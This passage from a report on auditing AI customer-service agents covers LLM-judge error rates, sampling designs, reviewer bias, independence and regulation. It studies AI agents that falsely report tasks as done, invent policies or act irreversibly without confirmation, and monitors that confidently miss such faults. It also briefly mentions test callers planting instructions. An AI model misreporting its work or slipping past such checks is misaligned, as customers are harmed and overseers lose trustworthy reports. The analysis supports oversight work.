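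| | Judges | All 200 flagged, with no false alarms in 100 clean runs (Mohammadi) | Same verdicts after a software update | False notes from an "expert" overturn correct verdicts in other kinds of task (Brown and colleagues) | About 10 seconds |
| Irreversible action without confirmation | People | Three annotators' telecoms averages run from 0.79 to 1.00; no figure per call (Singh and colleagues) | No figure | No figure | 24 to 36 minutes, for all twelve measures |
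| | Judges | Telecoms averages of about 0.19; no figure per call | No figure | May count a proper handover as a failure | No figure |
| Task failed, or falsely reported as done | People | Satisfaction ratings no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.44 (Bodhwani and colleagues) | No figure | Failed conversations can feel satisfying | No figure |
| | Judges | AUC of 0.73 for failed tasks (Bodhwani and colleagues) and at most 0.64 for false claims (Advani) | No figure | Confident wording; own model family | About 4 seconds |

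## Judge errors at scale, and how to choose what people check

Scoring every conversation with software removes the risk of missing a fault because nobody opened the conversation, but the software judge still passes some faulty conversations and flags many good ones. At 500,000 conversations a month, even a fairly accurate judge makes thousands of mistakes of both kinds, so the firm has to decide which verdicts people should check.

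### One month of flags

Suppose 0.5% of the AI agent's conversations contain a fault, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,000 | 24,875 | 26,875 |
| **Not flagged** | 500 | 472,625 | 473,125 |
| **Total** | 2,500 | 497,500 | 500,000 |

Only 7.4% of the flags are correct, because sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1. The judge also misses 500 faults, even though it scored every conversation.

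Error rates like these are plausible. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, one of the cheap decision models in Dialpad's study, on 3,000 mostly short answers, half of them invented. JEV, which had the evidence needed to check each answer, caught 80.1% of the invented ones and wrongly rejected 5.6% of the correct ones. GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much, caught 79.6% and wrongly rejected 2.9%. Some of the reference labels were wrong, so both models were probably more accurate than these figures suggest. However, a long conversation with a tool log is harder to judge than a short answer.

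Reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than raising sensitivity does. If the judge caught every fault, 9% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% of faults but its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the figure would be 29%.

### From the flagged rate to the fault rate

The judge flags 5.375% of conversations, more than ten times the true fault rate. A firm that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. Flags come from faulty conversations that the judge catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags, so

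flagged rate = sensitivity × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate).

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (5.375% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 0.5%, which is the true rate. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that is wider when the reference set is small.

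The interval matters a great deal when faults are rare. If the firm wrongly measures the false-alarm rate as 4.5%, the estimated fault rate rises to about 1.2%, or 5,800 faulty conversations instead of 2,500. If it measures 5.5%, the estimate falls below zero. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. For example, taking sensitivity as 70% gives an estimated fault rate of 0.58%.

Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 conversations that people have checked and found sound. Reference sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to correct a classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. It estimated the classifier's error rates from 70 pairs of one kind and 94 of the other, and set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged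 rate fell below the false-alarm rate. If the broadband company had only 94 sound conversations and the judge flagged five, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, and the estimated fault rate anywhere from zero to over 4%. Scoring more conversations would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the reference set.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that aims to work with few human labels by assuming in advance that the judge's error rates fall within set limits. For this judge, the limits on the false-alarm rate would have to be less than a percentage point apart to be of much use, and the firm would need good evidence for them.

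A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which reference conversations are used to test it. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 67% of an automated scorer's flags were correct on a set of hard cases and 96% on a representative sample, though the second figure rests on only 24 flags. Overall agreement was 92%, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the type of prompt. A contact centre could easily have the same problem if its judge is reliable on address changes but poor on disputed bills. It would then need a separate error rate for each type of call, especially if the mix of calls changes from month to month.

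No correction works if the judge's flags never reach anyone. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of the 100 test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula can only give zero or less.

The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the form, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. This was one company's set-up, but any firm can test its own by putting a known fault through the system and seeing whether it reaches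 a reviewer.

### Counting faults with people and software together

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not use the judge's error rates. People mark a random sample of conversations that the judge has also scored, and the firm subtracts the judge's average overcount in that sample from its flagged rate across all conversations. For example, if the judge flags 54 of 1,000 sampled conversations and people find five faulty, the overcount is 4.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from an overall flagged rate of 5.375% gives an estimated fault rate of 0.475%.

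Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this method gives more precise estimates than the older formula. But Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the share of faulty conversations in the marked set differs from the share in live traffic. A reference set with extra faulty conversations, which is best for measuring sensitivity, is therefore unsuitable for this method.

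When faults are rare, neither method beats having people read a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out a formula for when their corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human marks alone. By this formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both faulty and fault-free conversations helps only if the fault rate is between 17% and 83%. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time doesn't help if the fault rate is below about 1%. With the broadband company's judge, the corrected estimate would need about 17 times as many human marks as a plain random sample to be as precise.

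Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human reviews a judge can save. If a study would need n reviews without a judge, then with unlimited machine scores it still needs

n × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With a ρ² of 0.7, a study that needed 200 human reviews would still need at least 60. For the broadband company's judge, ρ² is only 0.055, so it could save at most 5.5% of the reviews. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using in such estimates if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only marginal gains from machine scores that correlated weakly with human ones.

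So a judge that catches four faults in five can be nearly useless for counting them, because false alarms make up most of its flags. It can still show people where to look. Kim recommends reading more of the cases where the judge predicts human marks poorly, and the same reasoning supports reading flagged conversations at a higher rate. The firm then weights the two groups by their real sizes:

fault rate = 5.375% × share faulty among flagged + 94.625% × share faulty among unflagged.

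Neither share depends on knowing the judge's error rates. To measure the 0.5% fault rate to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 19,100 conversations drawn at random from all conversations. They would need to read only 7,700 if they split them into 2,400 flagged conversations and 5,300 unflagged ones.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used a similar design to check software that removes signs of race from legal documents. A language model assessed 4,879 documents, and a person read 103 of them. Short documents were over five times as likely as long ones to be chosen for the person to read. The researchers had set those chances themselves, so they could correct for the imbalance exactly.

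### A two-stage design and its workload

A practical system should use fixed code wherever a rule is exact, such as a refund limit, a return deadline or a match between the billing system and the action log. The judge can then score everything else, and people can read the flagged conversations plus a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Suppose 1,000 of the month's 2,500 faults break exact rules and code finds them all without false alarms. The table assumes that reviewers spend half an hour on each conversation and never make mistakes.

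| Step | Conversations | Result | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks exact rules | 500,000 | 1,000 faults | None |
| Judge scores the rest | 499,000 | 26,075 flags | None |
| People read every flag | 26,075 | 1,200 faults | 13,000 hours |
| People read a random sample of unflagged conversations | 3,000 of 472,925 | About 2 faults | 1,500 hours |

This takes about 116 people, while a typical outsourced centre of this size has ten. Code has found two fifths of the faults but barely reduced the number of flags, because nearly all the flags come from conversations with no fault.

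The firm could reduce this work by having the judge quote the relevant lines and log entries. A reviewer might then settle a flag in five minutes, which would cut the 13,000 hours to about 2,200. A second, stronger judge could also recheck the flags. If it cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, 3,628 flags would remain. Reviewing these and the 3,000 unflagged conversations would take a team of ten the whole month, at about 11 minutes per conversation. The second judge would do worse if it made the same mistakes as the first.

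The unflagged sample is the only step that shows what the judge has missed, but a firm short of reviewers may be tempted to drop it because it finds only about two faults in 1,500 hours. Two faults in 3,000 conversations would mean that between about 40 and 1,140 of the month's unflagged conversations are faulty, at 95% confidence. The judge's sensitivity to faults that code can't catch would then be between 51% and 97%. That range is wide, but the firm couldn't estimate the sensitivity without the sample.

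*Beyond Simulations* (2026) did something similar with 20,000 real conversations between people and a mental-health AI. Clinicians read 600 of them, drawn at random from the whole set, without seeing the conclusions of the judge or a separate safety classifier. The study reports the rate of missed failures as a rule-of-three upper limit, which for 600 conversations is 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000. It notes that this limit doesn't account for failures the clinicians also missed.

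### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Some judges return a probability with each verdict, so a firm could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV and the stronger GPT-6 on public sets of short answers and pairs of answers. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. When JEV's confidence was lower, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%, so GPT-6 helped only on the uncertain cases.

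Using a threshold fixed in advance, JEV sent 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, JEV had to send 74% of pairs to GPT-6 to match GPT-6's accuracy, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

The weakness of this method is that nobody rechecks a confident mistake. On the two sets of pairs, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors, and GPT-6 in 25% to 41%. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborately written, but 1.5% of the time when the better answer was. Dialpad's study also found confident errors. Laskar and colleagues report that 12 of JEV's 14 confident errors on customers' requests came from choosing a listed purpose when none applied.

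This matters for contact centres because an AI agent's invented policy may well be fluent and detailed. The evidence the judge receives matters even more. When Li and colleagues gave JEV longer answers and nothing to check them against, it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. The two other models they tested did little better. A judge without the company's policies could therefore confidently pass an invented one, and the system would never send it to a person to check.

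The threshold has to suit the firm's own conversations. Li and colleagues found that choosing it cautiously, with about 100 local labels, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tried a newer version of JEV with a different stronger judge. On one set of answers, a threshold chosen elsewhere sent none of them to the stronger judge. The paper concludes that a few hundred local labels are needed.

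People can't replace the stronger judge at this scale. JEV's confidence was below 0.9 on 23% of items in the main comparison. At that rate, people would have to read about 114,000 of 500,000 conversations a month, which would take 57,000 hours. The random sample that people check should also include some conversations that the judge passed confidently, since its unchecked mistakes are there.

### When most flags are false

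The workload figures assume that reviewers give every conversation the same attention. In the two-stage example, fewer than one flag in 20 is right. A reviewer who reads 12 flagged conversations a day would find a real fault about every two days. If she read only unflagged conversations, she would find a fault about every six months.

Experiments outside contact centres suggest that people adapt to such odds. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a main task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the volunteers responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. A QA reviewer has more information, since she can read the conversation, and checking flags is her main task. But if she began to dismiss 19 flags in 20 after a glance, she could easily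 dismiss most of the real faults too.

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a transcript is a different task, but fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the unflagged sample contain a fault. If reviewers miss 30% of those faults, the firm's estimate of how many the judge missed will be 30% too low.

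The opposite error, trusting the software too much, is also well documented. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A reviewer who sees "no fault found" beside a transcript might defer in the same way, which would defeat the purpose of the unflagged sample, which is to check the judge.

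One remedy is to mix flagged and unflagged conversations in a single queue and hide the judge's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own. This takes longer, because reviewers have to look for faults themselves instead of checking a quoted line. A firm could do this only for the random samples it uses to measure the judge, and show reviewers the judge's evidence when they check other flagged conversations. It could also add conversations with known faults to the queue, which would make faults more common and let the firm measure how many of the known faults each reviewer catches.

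Reviewers miss defects even when they can't see the judge's verdict. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same 80 conversations without the judge's notes, and one reported defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had missed a real defect that the other caught. A firm could get some idea of how much its reviewers miss by having two people read part of the unflagged sample.

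### When to measure the judge again

A judge's error rates measured on one version of an AI agent may not apply to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used LLM judges to compare two models' answers to biology exam questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other. One judge was much worse at marking the better model's answers than the other model's, so a correction that used the same error rates for both put the better model 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put the better model ahead, but by 15 points.

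The work needed depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions, tools or harness | Have people mark new conversations from the new version |
| The judge's model or instructions | Rerun the judge on conversations people have already marked |
| The company's policy | Re-mark the reference conversations it affects, then rerun the judge |

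The first is the expensive one because people have to do the reading again. If the company updates its agent every week, a monthly sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations gives only 750 per version. Even if people found no faults in those 750, the missed-fault rate could still be 0.4%, almost as high as the overall fault rate in the example.

Fiedler sets no calendar interval. COPC's minimum of calibrating reviewers once a quarter would let about 13 weekly versions pass between checks, so a firm should measure again after each change. It should also rerun the judge every week on a fixed set of marked conversations, because a supplier can alter a hosted model without announcing it. This costs very little and needs no new human marks. When Li and colleagues reran JEV in a later round of tests, seven of its 350 verdicts on one set had changed, although the number it got right had changed by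 only one.

The flagged rate gives an even faster warning. With nearly 17,000 conversations a day, chance alone should rarely move it by more than about 0.35 percentage points, so a jump from 5.4% to 6.4% would stand out within a day. The jump could come from the agent, the judge or an unusual day of calls, and people would have to read some of the newly flagged conversations to find out which.

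## Independence, test calls and legal duties: what an audit adds

Outsiders have only the company's word for its QA results, even if it has measured its judge's errors carefully. The sixth premise of the argument for transfer is that the results reach someone independent who can act on them. QA results normally stay within the service team. When an AI agent takes the calls, the results may go only to the people who chose the agent, set it up and report how many calls it resolves.

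### What makes a check an audit

ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far set criteria are met. ERA's *Audit*, a web page from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition, with a note that auditors must not be responsible for what they examine.

That doesn't rule out internal audits. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is for companies that audit themselves or their suppliers, though outside bodies can also use it for certification audits or audits required by law. The broadband company's internal auditors could therefore audit its AI agent, provided they didn't build it and don't run it. The guidelines also cover the audit report, its distribution and the follow-up.

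An internal audit may satisfy the company's board, but a regulator or a business client would probably want an outside examiner, or at least a report addressed to them. The table compares ordinary QA with what such an audit would need.

| Requirement | What contact-centre QA usually provides | What an audit of an AI agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examiner | Supervisors did or shared the monitoring in 66% of firms in COPC's survey, and external teams did it in 2% | Someone who did not choose, build or run the agent |
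| Stated criteria | A scorecard whose items and weights managers can change | Criteria fixed before the test, including a tolerable failure rate |
| Sufficient evidence | Recordings of a small sample of calls | Conversations, action logs and account records for each important situation and version |
| Report to someone other than the operator | Scores and coaching notes for the service team | A report to the board, a regulator or a client, including anything the auditor could not check |
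| Follow-up | Coaching | A fix, repayment of affected customers and a new test |

QA is closest to an audit in its criteria and evidence, and a firm can improve both with better forms and records. Independence is harder to achieve, and AI agents may make it harder still. A reviewer who scores a colleague's call is judging someone else's work, but if she rewrites an AI agent's instructions because it misquoted the policy on bank fees, she will partly be judging her own work when she scores its calls next month.

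Independent auditors also need skill and authority. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, describes "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to bring about change. An auditor who can't read an action log would not meet this standard, nor would a skilled reviewer whom the head of service can overrule. The guidance adds that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the team's place in the organisation. Moving QA staff to another department would therefore not be enough by itself.

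An outside examiner can question the rules that reviewers work under. In audits of US tax phone lines, TIGTA's auditors challenged the flowchart that excused some errors. Reviewers working under that flowchart were less likely to do so.

### A claim that an auditor can test

A QA score of 95 means little to an outsider, because the company chose the questions and their weights. An auditor needs a claim specific enough to turn out false. The broadband company might claim:

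> Between January and March, at least 99.5% of customers who reported a double charge to the AI agent received the right sum in the right account within five working days, and the agent told them truthfully what it had done.

This defines whose conversations count, over what period, what a failure is and how many failures are tolerable. The auditor could test it by starting with the billing system's list of double charges and looking for those customers among the agent's conversations. The agent's list of refunds would be a poor starting point, because it would leave out anyone whose request the agent had misunderstood.

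Software can compare every sum and account number. The auditor should check this software too, for example by adding a few mismatches to a copy of the records and seeing whether the software finds them.

Checking whether the agent was truthful takes more reading. If the auditor draws 598 of these conversations at random and finds no failures of any kind, the result supports the 99.5% claim at 95% confidence. A sample with one failure would have to include about 950 conversations to support the same claim. The auditor should set the sample size and the number of failures allowed in advance, because reading more conversations until the result looks good would weaken the conclusion.

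Under ISO's guidelines, audit criteria can come from laws, standards or the company's own policies. A company could therefore pass an audit against a policy that is unfair to customers, so a useful report would state the criteria in full and identify who chose them.

### Who scores whom

Companies can now buy an AI agent and the tool that scores it from one supplier. *Introducing Microsoft Contact Center Intelligence* (Mazandarany, 2026) describes a product launched in October that offers agents, self-service, quality assurance and governance. Buying these together is convenient and probably makes it easier to give the scoring tool the agent's full logs.

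A supplier has an interest in good scores for its own agent. That interest is stronger when the supplier is paid by result, as under Zendesk's pricing, because a conversation wrongly marked "resolved" can add to the buyer's bill. Even if the supplier does not mean to flatter the agent, a judge built on the same model may share the agent's errors.

Other firms sell the checking separately. The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality* (2026) carries Cyara's November launch announcement for a product meant to cover every live conversation, whether the agent is human or AI. These are sellers' descriptions, not evidence that either product works.

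A separate checking firm may have no stake in the agent's sales, but it may not be independent of the company that runs the agent, which is its client. If that client chooses the questions and decides who sees the answers, the arrangement is closer to outsourced QA than to an audit. Payment alone doesn't rule out independence, since financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine. Fixed criteria and a report that the client can't edit would help protect the firm's independence.

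According to the announcement, businesses can also make sure a failure "never happens twice". That is a strong promise for an agent that may fail only some of the time in the same situation. Even if the agent handled the situation correctly 30 times in a row after a fix, its failure rate there could still be almost 10%.

A cheaper arrangement is to keep the supplier's tool for daily QA and have an outsider rescore a random sample from the original records. The outsider must choose the sample from a complete list of conversations and have access to the supplier's action logs. For the models it covers, the Federal Reserve's guidance treats validating suppliers' products as important even when the supplier keeps its code secret.

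### Mystery shoppers and simulated customers

In mystery shopping, someone poses as an ordinary customer, follows a script and records what the staff did. The shopper knows the right answer before she calls, whereas a reviewer of a real call has to work it out afterwards.

The counterpart for an AI agent is a simulated customer, usually a language model given a goal and some facts about the customer it plays. τ-bench and VAmoS Bench both work this way. The broadband company could give its simulated customer two accounts, with a double charge of £40 on one of them, and have it ask for a refund. The test passes if the agent credits £40 to the right account, leaves the other unchanged and describes the refund truthfully. The company can run this test on a copy of its systems before each release, varying the customer's wording and patience.

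Test calls are very good at finding rare faults in known situations. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations comes from someone closing a dead relative's account, and the agent wrongly charges an exit fee in a tenth of them, so the fault occurs in one conversation in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 3 million random conversations, or six months of the agent's traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing it. Thirty simulated calls about a dead relative's account give a 96% chance, because the fault can occur in every one.

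The company could run 30 calls in each of 200 such situations, or 6,000 calls per release. Code can grade many of them because the tester has already written down the correct final state of each account. Testers can also simulate callers who lie about their identity or try to plant instructions, rather than wait for a real attacker.

Even if all 6,000 calls are clean, the rule of three does not justify concluding that live conversations have a fault rate below 0.05%. The rule needs a random sample of live conversations, but the testers chose these situations themselves. If nobody thought of customers with two accounts, the tests provide no evidence about them, however many times the company runs the other 200 situations.

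The test environment may also be easier than the real one. A simulated billing system that always replies promptly would never produce the lost reply that led to two refunds in the earlier example. Simulated customers may explain their problems more clearly than a worried person on a bad line.

Test calls to the live service can fill part of this gap. A tester with a marked account phones the ordinary number and reads out new bank details. Because she knows which digits she said, she can catch a speech-recognition error that the transcript, action log and billing system all repeat. She can also ask the same question on twenty different days and compare the answers.

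An outside tester should keep some scripts secret from the supplier and replace them regularly. Otherwise engineers can tune the agent to pass those scripts without improving it much elsewhere. When reviewers find an unfamiliar fault in live conversations, testers should also add the situation that produced it to the test set. If the test set already contained that situation, they need to find out why the test missed the fault.

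### Recording and monitoring in financial services

Financial firms have some of the most detailed duties to record and check conversations, but these cover less than one might expect.

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, sets recording rules for investment business, such as dealing in shares or managing a portfolio, in *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications*. Firms covered by the rules must take all reasonable steps to record relevant calls and keep copies of electronic messages. They must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the FCA asks. The rules don't apply to a broadband company and generally wouldn't cover a bank's calls about lost cards.

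Firms must also monitor the records of orders and transactions, including the related conversations, periodically and in a "proportionate and risk-based manner". This monitoring checks whether the firm follows the recording rules, not whether customers generally received good answers.

Read literally, the recording duty might not cover conversations that an AI agent handles without staff. The duty applies to equipment that a firm provides to "an employee or contractor" or allows them to use, and an AI agent is neither. But firms must also keep their recording arrangements "technology-neutral", which suggests that the duty does cover these conversations, so a cautious firm would record them too.

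FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, included a new section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to a summary by the compliance consultancy ACA Global, *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, firms must supervise and archive chatbot conversations like any other communications, and they remain responsible for work they outsource.

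FINRA's 2026 oversight report also covers AI systems that carry out tasks. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that carrying out tasks brings these systems under FINRA's central rules on supervision and record-keeping. The worry is that software may take a step that a member of staff would have had to supervise or document. RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda* lists logs, tracking of model versions and "structured sampling by subject matter experts" among the suggested controls, but gives no sampling rate.

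### US bank guidance that leaves AI agents out

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, which replaced the main US guidance on model risk from 2011, recommends that banks validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it as conditions change. These practices would suit an AI agent well.

However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion covers AI agents built on language models and the LLM judges that score them. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from one of the other two regulators, repeats it. Banks must decide on suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management. An older, non-generative program that classifies calls could still fall within the guidance, so a bank that replaced it with an LLM judge might move its call scoring out of scope.

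The guidance isn't binding on banks, even for the models it covers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. CRA's July analysis, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), reported that the regulators planned to request information on generative and agentic AI.

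### Whether a customer-service agent is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

An ordinary customer-service agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and general customer service isn't on it. The draft also excludes from the credit category systems that help people fill in credit applications or that handle complaints about loan decisions, provided they don't assess creditworthiness themselves. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, according to its web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk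 AI systems*, so the final wording may differ.

An agent's classification can change with its duties. If the broadband company's agent also gave new applicants a credit score that determined whether they could have a contract, it would become high-risk, because telecoms are an essential service under the draft. This would be true even if a person approved each decision, or if the credit check moved to a separate component that still fed into the decision.

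Software that scores human staff looks more likely to be high-risk than the AI agent. Annex III covers systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, and the draft includes ratings of work quality that go into employees' files. An LLM judge that scores human agents' calls for their managers would seem to fit, but the same judge would not if it scored only AI agents. This makes sense as protection for workers, but it means the high-risk rules may apply to software that scores how a human agent greets a customer and not to an AI agent that issues refunds.

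The draft excludes tools that help workers by flagging possible mistakes only to them. Under the 2026 amendments, high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

One AI Act duty does apply to ordinary customer-service agents. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An auditor can check this with a few test calls. The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises, require companies to keep relevant data, and appoint independent auditors to help it.

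The FCA's recording rules, the US bank guidance and the AI Act set no sampling rate for AI agents' conversations and no accuracy standard for LLM judges. CMS sets one of the few official sampling rates, five calls a month, but it applies to each human member of staff. A firm whose monitoring must be "proportionate" therefore has to choose its own sampling rate and accuracy standard and be ready to defend them. Companies without such duties can still be liable for what their agents tell customers, as Air Canada was.

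### When internal QA is enough

Some AI agents don't justify the cost of an independent audit. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes AI agents, but it has a sensible principle for such cases. A bank that judges a model immaterial may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more.

An auditor would probably add little for a shop's agent that only gives opening hours and stock levels. A wrong answer could waste a customer's afternoon, but she would find out quickly and could complain. Nobody outside the shop relies on a claim about the agent's accuracy, and the shop loses sales when the agent is wrong. Reviewers could read a few hundred conversations after each update and follow up complaints.

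The case against starts with errors that customers don't notice. Suppose the broadband company's agent wrongly denies £12 in bank fees in 0.5% of its 500,000 monthly conversations. Customers lose £30,000 a month and the company saves that amount, but few customers complain and satisfaction scores stay high. Internal QA might find the fault, but the company has less reason to look for it than if it were losing the money itself.

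Agents that seem harmless can also have dangerous powers. Meta's tool for helping people back into their Instagram accounts may have looked like routine support, but it could send password-reset links to strangers. A company should judge the stakes by the worst thing an agent can do with its tools, not by the questions it usually answers, and should reassess them whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

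Internal QA therefore seems sufficient when mistakes do little harm, are easy to reverse and are obvious to the customer, and when no outsider needs assurance. The company has an interest in deciding that its agent meets those conditions, so someone independent should check the decision. This check mostly means reviewing the agent's tools and permissions, which is much less work than a full audit. A few test calls about prices and refunds are worth adding, because even an agent with no tools can promise a customer money.
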